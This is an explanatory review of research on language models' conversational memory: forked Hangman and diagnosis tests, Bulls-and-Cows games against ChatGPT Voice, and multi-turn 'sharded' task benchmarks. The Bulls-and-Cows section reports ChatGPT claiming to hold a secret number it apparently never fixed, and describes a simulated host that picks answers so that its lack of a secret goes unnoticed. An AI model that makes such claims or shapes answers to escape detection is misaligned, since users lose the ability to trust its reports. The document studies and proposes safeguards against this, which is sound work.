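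Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, by having a simple program play two guessing games with them. One was Hangman. In the other, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis, and the program asked about symptoms.

After four turns, they split each game into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the game so far. The model passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the other four. It also failed if it had already given the secret away in the conversation. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory.

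| What the model had besides the transcript | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four systems that retrieve facts from the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. For comparison, a model that answered each of the five questions independently, saying yes with probability p, would pass with probability p(1 − p)⁴. This is about 3% if p is one half, and at most 8%. On Hangman, the plain models did little better than that. The 26% on diagnosis came from the larger gpt-oss model, which often chose the same illness, sarcoidosis. Some of its passes may therefore reflect a strong preference rather than a remembered choice, and the test can't distinguish the two.

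Retrieval systems didn't help on Hangman because they store only what appears in the conversation, and the secret word never appeared there. One system stored notes that the user wanted to play Hangman and had guessed an H. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval systems do no better than plain models, but one of the systems raised the larger gpt-oss model's score on the diagnosis task from 26% to 50%. They don't explain this increase.

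Private notes worked best when a fixed step in the software updated them after every reply. When the model itself decided whether to rewrite its notes, scores on Hangman fell to between 12% and 78%. On Hangman, keeping all the reasoning worked about as well as the notes but used roughly ten times as much text. The low scores on diagnosis, 16% and 18%, came from the smaller Qwen3 model, which tended to name the illness in its replies, a mistake that notes can't prevent.

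The models also failed in different ways. The smaller gpt-oss model usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed, while the larger one often accepted several different words in Hangman. The larger model's results changed little when the game was split after two, six or eight turns instead of four. It passed 8 to 18% of the time with the transcript alone and 96 to 98% with private notes.

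### Counting the possible secrets in Bulls-and-Cows

The forked test shows whether a model has a stable secret, but not when a game becomes inconsistent. That point can be identified exactly in Bulls-and-Cows, a number game similar to Mastermind. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero, which leaves 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place (+) and how many are in the number but in the wrong place (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

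The *consistent set* contains every secret that fits all the answers so far. If f(s, g) is the correct answer to guess g for secret s, and the host has answered guesses g₁ … gₜ with r₁ … rₜ, then:

Cₜ = { s : f(s, gᵢ) = rᵢ for every i ≤ t }

The set can only shrink. If it becomes empty, no number fits the host's answers, and no later answer can repair the contradiction.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice. A web page read the guesses aloud in Turkish, and the experimenter typed in ChatGPT's replies. The page chose each guess at random from the consistent set, so the reply "+5, you win" always fitted the earlier answers.

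In the fourth game, ChatGPT's first answer, −2 to a guess without a zero, reduced the possibilities from 27,216 to 6,864. The next four answers left 810, 167, 20 and then 2. The page guessed one of the two remaining numbers, and ChatGPT's answer ruled it out, leaving only 73685. When the page guessed 73685, the only consistent answer was +5, but ChatGPT answered +2, so no number fit all of its answers.

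When the player then gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT said 34785. This doesn't fit even the answer it had just given. Compared with 34785, the guess 73685 has the 8 and the 5 in the right place and the 7 and the 3 in the wrong place, so it should have scored +2−2.

| Game | Numbers left after each answer | Answer that emptied the set | Answers that would have fitted | Number named at the end |
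|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | +1−3 | +5, +2−3 or +1−2 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of 8 answers |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | +1−2 | +5 or +3−2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | +1−3 | Ten answers, including +5 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | +2 | +5 only | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | +1−3 | +5 or +1−4 | None; it said it had forgotten |

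In every game, ChatGPT claimed at the start to have a number and later contradicted itself. Until the contradiction, the set of numbers consistent with its answers shrank about as fast as it would with an honest host, so the early answers gave the player no sign of a problem. In the fifth game, it answered +1−3 five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself instead of comparing digits.

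The study covers only five games, all played on one account, in one language and on one day. ChatGPT's long-term memory was on, so an earlier game could in principle have affected a later one. The experimenter recorded no misheard guesses, and anyone can check the entries against the published transcripts.

A bigger problem is that the contradictions alone don't show that ChatGPT had no number. A host that had a number but scored the guesses badly would also contradict itself, and comparing five digits is easy to get wrong. The argument that there was no number depends mainly on how the system keeps information, and OpenAI doesn't document whether the voice product keeps reasoning between turns. The Hangman test is better on this point because the model is asked about the secret directly, and the result doesn't depend on scoring.

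### How quickly a host without a secret gets caught

Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that play without a secret number. The simplest one ignores earlier turns and gives each guess an answer that would be plausible for a first guess. It has contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and 100% after seven. Early answers are unlikely to cause a contradiction because thousands of numbers are still possible and almost any answer fits some of them. With an honest host, the count of possible numbers typically falls from 3,864 after one guess to 542 after two, about 54 after three and 5 after four, so most answers to the fifth guess are impossible.

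Another simulated host usually takes the earlier turns into account. If it does so on 95% of turns, it still contradicts itself in 12% of games. The share of games with a contradiction rises to 24% if it does so on 90% of turns, and to 41% at 80%. An average game lasts about six guesses, and the chance that the 95% host ignores the history at least once in six turns is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Only about half of the games where this happens end in a contradiction, because an answer that ignores the history can still fit it by luck.

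ChatGPT's results in the five games best match those expected from a host that respects the history on about 30% of turns, though any rate up to 60% fits reasonably well. At 90%, the probability of five contradictions in five games would be 0.0005. The estimate is rough because it comes from only five games, and it assumes that lapses are independent, which may be wrong for a model that repeats its last answer.

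### Perfect consistency without a secret

A host without a secret can also avoid every contradiction. Suppose 20 numbers are left, and eight of them would give the answer +1−2 to the next guess. If an honest host's secret is equally likely to be any of the 20, the probability of that answer is 8/20. A host without a secret can pick one of the 20 at random, answer as if it were the secret, and forget it, which gives the same probability. If the answer is +1−2, the same eight numbers remain in both cases, all equally likely, and the same reasoning applies to the next guess.

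The two hosts therefore produce the same games with the same probabilities. In 300 simulated games with each host, the games took 5.92 guesses on average for both. After any game, some number fits all the answers, but the host with a secret chose it at the start, while for the other host the last few answers settled it. Forking the game would expose the difference, because the host without a secret would name different numbers in different branches.

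To play this way, a model has to work out before every reply which numbers still fit its earlier answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite a 2025 benchmark in which models struggled with this kind of deduction. A model better at it would contradict itself less often, but its claim to have picked a number would still be false, and the falsehood would be harder to detect.

A host that hasn't committed to a number can cheat the player. One simulated host always gives the answer that leaves the most possibilities open. It never contradicts itself, so a player who checked every answer at the end would find nothing wrong, but the games take 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than with an honest host.

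### Sealing the secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a protocol that moves the secret out of the model. It relies on a hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string is easy, but working back from the string to the text, or finding a second text with the same string, is practically impossible. The protocol has three steps:

1. **Commit.** Before the first guess, a server picks a random number s and a long random string ρ, called a salt. It stores both where the model can't read them, and publishes the hash h = SHA256(ρ‖s), where ‖ means that one follows the other.
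2. **Score.** For each guess, the model calls a small program on the server, which compares the digits and returns the answer. The model only passes it on.
3. **Reveal.** At the end, the server releases s and ρ. The user's app computes the hash again and checks that it matches h.

Without the salt, a player could instantly hash all 27,216 numbers and see which one matched. The hash shows that the server fixed the number before play began, and once the number is public, the player can also check every score.

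In voice mode, the assistant would read out only the first eight characters of the hash, while the app shows all of it. The full hash matters because eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest server could quickly find another number and salt that match them.

Putting the number in a hidden system message would be simpler. The model could then stay consistent, but it would still have to score the guesses itself, a user might get it to reveal the number, and nobody could verify afterwards that the number hadn't changed. Kocakir and Ugurdag haven't yet tested their protocol with a live assistant. If the assistant has neither tools nor hidden storage, they suggest that it say so before the game and offer to be the guesser instead.

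Publishing a hash of a secret word only helps if the model can also store the word. In the Hangman game where the word changed from GALAXY to JUNGLE, Gemini offered to restart and print a hash of its word. Even with a correct hash, Gemini couldn't have recovered the word from it on the next turn.

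## The same task given in one message and over several

In the guessing games, the missing information was a secret that the model had never chosen. In most conversations, the user has the information and gives it to the model gradually. Models do much worse on many tasks when they receive information this way, even if the user eventually tells them everything they need.

### How dialogue differs from a single request

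In *single-shot generation*, the model gets one complete request and answers it once, with no earlier turns. In a dialogue, each reply also depends on the earlier turns, which makes dialogue a different kind of interface:

- **Information arrives in parts.** The first message may state only a goal, and a later one can change what the right answer is.
- **The model has to choose between answering and asking.** If it answers early, it has to guess the missing details. Suppose a request leaves four details open and the model guesses each one correctly 70% of the time. All four guesses are right in only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of cases. A question avoids the guesswork but costs the user a turn.
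- **The model's output becomes its input.** A wrong guess in the first reply is still in the context when the model writes the fifth. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies how much of a model's later behaviour comes from its own accumulated replies.
- **The user reacts.** After seeing a draft, the user may correct it, accept it or want something else. This is a large part of the appeal of chat, since people often can't say exactly what they want until they see an attempt.

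A fair comparison has to give the model the same information both ways. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, state the condition formally. If I(·) is the task-relevant information in a text, then a single request q matches a conversation with user messages u₁ … uₙ when

I(q) = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … ∪ I(uₙ)

and no single message contains all of it. Any difference in the model's scores then comes from how the user delivered the information.

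### Splitting one task into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on a large scale. It won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and its code is public as Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

The researchers turned tasks from existing single-message tests into *sharded tasks*, which are split into pieces that the user reveals one turn at a time. In one example, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister, and the question is when he will have enough.

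| Turn | What the user reveals | What the model can work out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready? | Nothing |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing, without a target |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none of them melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours, because he gains only 12 an hour |

A model that answers after the fourth message gives a sensible answer that turns out to be wrong. To get the task right, it has to discard that answer when a later message mentions the melting.

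A language model split each task into pieces and reworded them. To test whether the pieces still contained the whole task, the researchers joined them in one message and ran a model on it ten times, then shuffled all but the first piece and ran it ten more times. They rejected any task on which either version scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers also reviewed every remaining task.

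GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It saw the whole task and the conversation so far, and chose which piece of the task to reveal next, so it could answer the tested model's questions with the relevant piece. It was instructed to be lazy and brief, to reveal at most one piece per turn, and to ask no questions. Nobody told the tested model that the request would arrive in parts. Software sorted each of the tested model's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or a complete answer, and graded the complete answers. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, and the best answer counted. This scoring favours the conversations, because a single message gets only one attempt.

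There were five conditions. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then a final message that lists them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
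| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

### The main results

The main experiment used the first three conditions, with 15 models from eight families and six kinds of task. Each task had 90 to 120 examples, and each model attempted each example ten times per condition, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

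| Task | What the model writes | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | The answer to a school word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
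| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time. The average relative drop was 39%, so a model that scored 90 on full requests would score about 55. With the pieces joined in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so neither rewording the request nor dividing it into pieces explains most of the loss. Small models lost more from the rewording than large ones did.

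Stronger models didn't keep much more of their performance when the task was spread over several messages. The 15 models kept between 51% and 66% of it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about the same share as models that were far weaker on full requests. The two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, also did worse over several messages.

The kind of task mattered more. Laban and colleagues also tried translation, with the user supplying two new sentences per turn, and found no loss in either of the two models they tested. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation but leaves the earlier part correct. The researchers expect the largest losses on tasks like the snowball problem, where the last piece changes the whole answer.

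### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60% can mean that a model always solves 60% of the tasks, or that it solves most tasks about 60% of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the ten runs on each task and averaged them over tasks:

- **Average performance**, P, is the mean score.
- **Aptitude**, A, is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run.
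- **Unreliability**, U, is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

The paper illustrates them with ten tasks and ten runs of each:

| How often the model succeeds | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on nine tasks, never on one | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Always on six tasks, never on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In six runs out of ten on three tasks, seven out of ten on six, never on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

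If the first row is the score on full requests, the model in the second row can no longer do three of the tasks. The model in the third row can still do all nine, but none of them reliably.

The real results were closer to the third row. Aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112% when requests were sharded instead of given in full. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in its good runs and from 68 to 24 in its bad runs.

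These numbers are easy to misread because four of the six tasks are marked only right or wrong. On such a task, a good run scores 100 if the model succeeds at least twice in ten tries, and a bad run scores 0 if it fails at least twice. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every task, its aptitude would hardly change, but its unreliability would jump from roughly 10 to 95. The rise in unreliability therefore largely reflects the fall in the average. It also shows that the failures are spread over many tasks that the model sometimes solves, so a user whose conversation goes badly has a fair chance of success with the same task in a new conversation.

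### What didn't help much

Splitting a task into fewer, larger pieces doesn't prevent the harm, which starts with the second turn. Laban and colleagues split 31 of the more complex tasks into one to eight pieces and tested two models. GPT-4o's good runs scored 100 with everything in one message, 87 with two pieces and 90 with eight. Its bad runs scored 81, 38 and 19. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference beyond two, but this fits GPT-4o-mini's results better than GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o's bad-run score halved between two pieces and eight.

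They also tried reducing randomness by setting the *temperature* to 0. Temperature controls how random the draw of each token is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full requests, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Some randomness remains at this setting because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. These rarely matter in a single reply, but in a conversation one different word in the first reply can change all the later ones.

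Warning the model helped even less. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The model's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained about 7 points on code and lost 6 on actions.

Repeating earlier information worked better. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message closed 18% of the gap between sharded and full requests for GPT-4o, and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. A recap at the end closed about half of the gap for both models, but a real user doesn't know in advance which message will be the last.

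The recap result also suggests why scores fall. The recap's final message contains every piece, just as the joined list does. It differs mainly in that it follows the old conversation and tells the model its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the list alone, although the recap condition gave it more attempts. So about 14 points of the loss remain even when the model has the complete request in one message, and the old conversation is the most likely cause. The paper therefore advises users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new chat.

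### Four proposed causes

One of the paper's sample conversations shows a model getting lost. The user asks the small Llama-3.1-8B model for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Before the user says what Andrew baked, the model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates their calories. Over the next turns, the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, each with a third of the calories of the normal size. The model treats these as the fifth and sixth kinds and goes back to adjust the invented croissant. It correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and, in its last reply, 45,000 for the muffins, but it gives 45,000 as its answer and never adds the two to get 85,000.

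Laban and colleagues looked for patterns like this across their conversations and propose four causes.

The first is answering too early. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 31 on average, compared with 64 when it waited until the last fifth. But the researchers didn't control when the model answered. A model may answer early on problems that are misleading in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much waiting would help.

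The second is relying too much on earlier attempts. Successive answers grew longer, and by the end of a conversation they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to full requests. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. This is consistent with the model repeatedly patching an old answer and leaving in parts that nobody had asked for.

The third is that the model neglects the middle of the conversation. The summary task shows this because the model must cite its documents, which arrive in batches. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, compared with 8% each for the second and third.

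The fourth is writing too much. Among runs of the same model on the same task, those with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, against 35.6 for the longest. The pattern held for five of the six tasks. Longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with things the user said. The reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the others, which could be why reasoning didn't protect them. Long replies could also be a result of a conversation going badly rather than a cause.

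The causes overlap. The invented pastries, for example, are an early answer, a long reply and a mistake that the model keeps using.

### Is the user's intent the real problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores drop but give a different reason. They argue that the model can still do the task and fails because it can't tell what the user wants. They split the probability of a reply R in a context C into two factors, summed over the user's possible intentions I:

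P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intention, and the second is how well it infers the intention from the conversation. The paper argues that in a long conversation the first stays about the same and the second gets worse. People write short, incomplete messages that fit many intentions, and when the intention is unclear, the model assumes what the average user would mean. On this view, answering early is a reasonable policy, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

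The researchers repeated four of the tasks on newer models, with the pieces always in a logical order. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still fell from above 90% to 48.5%, so a confusing order can't be the main cause.

From the theory they draw a strong conclusion: larger models and better training can't close the gap, because facts that the user left out are "simply absent" from the context. This is true of the early turns. After the fourth message in the snowball problem, no model could know that the snowballs melt. But by the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has revealed every piece, and the joined list shows that the pieces are enough. The argument can be put in the paper's own terms. It measures uncertainty about the user's intention with entropy, written H, and extra text can never increase entropy on average:

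H(I | pieces, model's replies) ≤ H(I | pieces)

An ideal reader would therefore understand the user at least as well from the full conversation as from the joined list. GPT-4o scored 59 from the conversation and 91 from the list, so it made poor use of information it had. The simulated user sometimes garbled or omitted a piece, but Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that about 98% were valid.

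Other evidence supports this view. Liu, Zhu and colleagues themselves write later in their paper that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user wants them applied. Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and rewriting couldn't supply facts missing from the conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec closed most of the gap with training alone. In sharded conversations, the five small models they trained reached 92% to 100% of their single-message maths scores.

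The paper also takes the similar loss across models as a sign that they all fall back on the same average user. It puts the loss at about 60%, but in Laban and colleagues' results the models kept roughly 60% of their performance and lost roughly 40%. The loss is similar across models, but shared training habits would explain that just as well as a shared picture of the user.

A narrower version of the argument is better supported. Liu, Zhu and colleagues observe that a model often takes a user's next fragment as approval of what it has just assumed. When someone says "he also baked 300 muffins", the model takes this as confirmation that its list of pastries was right so far. This failure to understand the user would explain why early guesses survive. It is compatible with Laban and colleagues' account and adds a reason for the second cause they give. Whether models misread the habits of particular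 people remains untested here, because all the conversations used one simulated user with one style.

### Newer models and the database puzzle

Laban and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reused 414 of the sharded tasks in a benchmark called Intent-Eval and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when its pieces were spread over several turns. In other parts of the benchmark, the user proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it.

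The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Intent-Eval scores only the last reply, so a model gets no credit for a correct answer that it later spoils. Its single message is also the original request, not the pieces joined together, so the 36-point gap includes any loss from rewording. That loss is probably small for most models, but it can matter. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

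Averaging Intent-Eval's results by task shows that the overall figure hides large differences:

| Task | One message, average | Several turns, average | Several turns, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 87% | 75% | 25% and 99% |
| Maths | 94% | 64% | 34% and 77% |
| Actions | 95% | 46% | 38% and 56% |
| Database | 91% | 39% | 22% and 43% |

On code, the best recent models do almost as well when a task is given over several messages as when it is given in one. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 96% with one message and 93% with several, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 98% and 95%, and a third model scored 99% both ways. Models therefore don't always get lost when a task is spread over several turns.

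On the database task, by contrast, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43%, regardless of size. Claude Sonnet 5 got 42%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 38%. On the actions task, Llama-3.1-8B got the best score, even though it was the weakest model on the other three tasks. When models of such different ability get nearly the same score, or their order reverses, something other than ability may be limiting the scores, possibly the test itself.

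Strict marking may partly explain the low scores when a task is given over several messages. The grader runs the model's query and the reference query on a database and compares the results. In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, the user first asks for large stores, then explains what "large" means, and finally says to return only the store names. A model that finds the right stores but keeps the number of products as a second column scores zero. Strictness alone can't explain the low scores, because the same kind of marking gives about 91% on single messages. It could explain them in combination with the tendency to leave parts of old answers in place, since strict marking counts an answer with such leftovers as a complete failure.

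Lost information is a less likely explanation. The database tasks come from Laban and colleagues' set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.5% when the pieces of each task were joined in one message. A manual check of 2,345 messages from Intent-Eval's simulated user found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a piece did so properly.

The training results in the same paper show that models can score above 43% on the database tasks. After training on similar conversations, Google's Gemma 4 rose from 42% to 64%, and three smaller models reached between 46% and 50%. So a good part of the shortfall comes from how the models behave. But none of them got near its single-message score, and the test could be responsible for some of the remaining gap. It would help to know whether all the models fail on the same tasks, and how they score on the joined pieces with Intent-Eval's grader. Until that is known,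 the database figures are weak evidence about how lost a model gets, and they pull the overall average down.

Tests of this kind can contain hidden faults. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a similar set of 504 conversations, in which each task came with a list of the pieces of information a model needs before it can answer. Eight people checked the set and found a systematic error in the lists, which included pieces that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway. After repairs, 423 conversations remained.

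### Simulated users and real patients

Another limitation of all these experiments is that no real person took part. The simulated user gives one fact at a time, regardless of what the model says. It rarely objects when the model invents details, such as four pastries, whereas a real user might well question them, since the logs of real chats showed that users often correct models.

In other ways the simulated user is easier to deal with than a person. It states its goal in the first message, never changes its mind, and always ends up giving all the necessary information. For these reasons, Laban and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the problem. People do leave out details in practice. In an experiment the paper cites, hired participants had to pass on a complete task through a chat window, and they did so only 34% of the time.

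Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tried to make simulated users more realistic. Most simulated users are assistant models told to act like users, and they tend to be too clear and cooperative. The researchers instead trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model did. This supports the view that tests with prompted assistant models as users overstate how well the assistant performs. But the trained model also phrases things less directly, so some of the extra failures may come from requests that were harder to understand rather than from the number of turns.

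Real conversations would provide stronger evidence, but they are hard to compare with single messages. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 threads from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified medical professionals questions and then follow up. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads in order, keeping each model's own replies in the context. GPT-4o then graded every reply against the professional's answer as correct (100), partly correct (50) or wrong (0).

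All five models did worse on later questions. To find out why, the researchers ran the threads again with the professionals' real answers in place of the models' earlier replies. If the models' own mistakes were causing the decline, this should have improved their later answers.

| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after the professionals' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
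| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Only Claude Haiku clearly improved. Three models got worse, and Gemini's small gain could be due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline happens because the later questions are harder. This is plausible because follow-up questions are often about what remains unresolved after the first answer.

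The control measures difficulty only indirectly, though, because it counts as difficulty everything that better earlier answers fail to fix, including any trouble the models have with longer conversations in general. The professionals' answers also averaged 62 words, while the models' averaged between 227 and 386. A model that reads short answers labelled as its own may start to write short answers too, and lose marks for leaving out a warning that the professional gave. This could explain why good answers in the context made three models worse, but the study doesn't test it.

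The patient threads also have no matching single message that asks for the same thing as the whole thread, and that comparison is what makes the sharded experiments informative. Each question in a thread is new and has its own answer. Without a match, a decline over the turns of a real conversation can't show that the model got lost. The patient study doesn't count against the sharded results either, because the sharded experiments keep the task the same and change only how it is delivered. A direct test would have real people give models the same tasks both in one message and over several.

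## Rejected requests and earlier mistakes that stay in the conversation

In the sharded experiments, everything the user revealed stayed true until the end. Real users also change their minds, drop their own suggestions, and move on to other tasks. Their old requests stay in the transcript, so at every turn the model has to work out from the whole text which requirements still hold. Its own earlier replies stay there too, including any mistakes.

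### Four bags of onions or two

Intent-Eval, a benchmark from Chen and colleagues, tests how well models track what is active in a conversation. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. After the user mentions the 4 bags, the researchers either let the conversation continue or insert two more user messages.

| Condition | The two inserted messages | Bags that count | Right answer |
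|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 4 | $300 |
| Neutral | Two questions about how the number of bags matters | 4 | $300 |
| Retained | A proposal of 2 bags, then "Ignore that revision" | 4 | $300 |
| Revised | The same proposal, then "Let it change as proposed" | 2 | $150 |

The user then gives the weight and the price, and the grader checks only the last reply. In the other tasks, the proposal changes a function's name, a condition in a database query, or a value in a command sent to other software.

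A model might do worse after an accepted change just because the new version of the task is harder. The researchers therefore also put the tasks in single messages. One version states the revised task directly, with 2 bags from the start. Two others state the original task and then add the proposal and the user's decision at the end of the same message. These are the averages for eight models:

| What the user says | One message | Several turns |
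|---|---|---|
| The original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| The original task, with two neutral questions | – | 51.0% |
| The revised task, stated directly | 90.9% | – |
| A change, proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| A change, proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Compared with the uninterrupted dialogue, performance fell by 4.43 points with neutral questions, 5.55 after an accepted change and 8.06 after a rejected change. The revised tasks were barely harder when stated directly. The drop after a rejection is the most surprising, because a model that ignored both inserted messages would have lost no points.

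Some of this loss comes from having two extra turns of any kind. Compared with neutral questions, a rejection lowers the score by 3.63 points and an acceptance by 1.12. But more than half of the loss after neutral questions comes from three models' code tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on code after two questions about the function's name, while its total on the other tasks hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain this drop. Because it is so sharp and limited to one kind of task, it may have more to do with the form of the last reply than with confusion about the request. For example, the model might not have written out the whole program again.

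The loss after a rejection is more even across tasks, at about 11 points on maths, 10 on code, 7 on databases and 5 on actions. It varies more between models. The small Qwen3-8B lost 19 points, GPT-5.6-Luna lost 9, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 2.

Dialogue isn't the only cause, because the models also have some trouble with withdrawn requests in a single message. With no earlier replies to interfere, an accepted change still lowered the score by 5.74 points compared with stating the revised task directly, and a rejected change lowered it by 7.52. The relative drop is larger in a dialogue, where a rejection lowers the score by about 15% of its original value, compared with 8% in a single message.

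### Do the errors come from the rejected text?

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat anything mentioned in a conversation as if it were in effect. Two of their examples fit this. In one, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, and the user proposes $0.90 but then drops the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway. In the other, the user accepts a change in Greta's car payment from 20% to 21% of her pay, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20%.

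To see how common this is, the researchers took tasks that a model got right in the uninterrupted dialogue but wrong after a proposal, and searched the wrong replies for inactive content, meaning the rejected value or the one the user had replaced. Across ten models, inactive content appeared in 446 of 748 (59.6%) new errors after a rejection and in 201 of 649 (31.0%) after an accepted change. On maths, the shares were 67.7% and 47.9%.

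These shares support the explanation, but they probably overstate how many errors it accounts for. The search covered explanations and code comments, so a reply that correctly noted that the 2 bags no longer applied and then multiplied wrongly would count. Many of the new errors may also have nothing to do with the proposal. The accuracy figures for the ten models imply a net loss of only about 400 tasks after a rejection, so roughly 350 tasks must have gone from wrong to right. After an accepted change, the net loss was about 210. Models are unreliable enough over several turns that rerunning the same dialogue would also produce new errors. The researchers don't report how often the inactive value appears in correct replies, which would give a baseline.

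### Rejecting one proposal after another

For 372 of the 414 tasks, the researchers wrote four different proposals about the same requirement, and the user rejected each in turn. In a parallel version, the user asked neutral questions instead. The main results are for four small or mid-sized open models.

| Rounds added | Neutral questions | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
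| 1 | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After four rejections, accuracy was 20.8 points lower than at the start, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of questions. Three quarters of the loss came with the first rejection, and the fourth made no further difference. The total is larger than the eight-model average would suggest because these four models are especially sensitive to rejection, losing 15 points after a single one. Four rounds of neutral questions about something else after a rejection lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points.

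### Revising a detail and switching to another task

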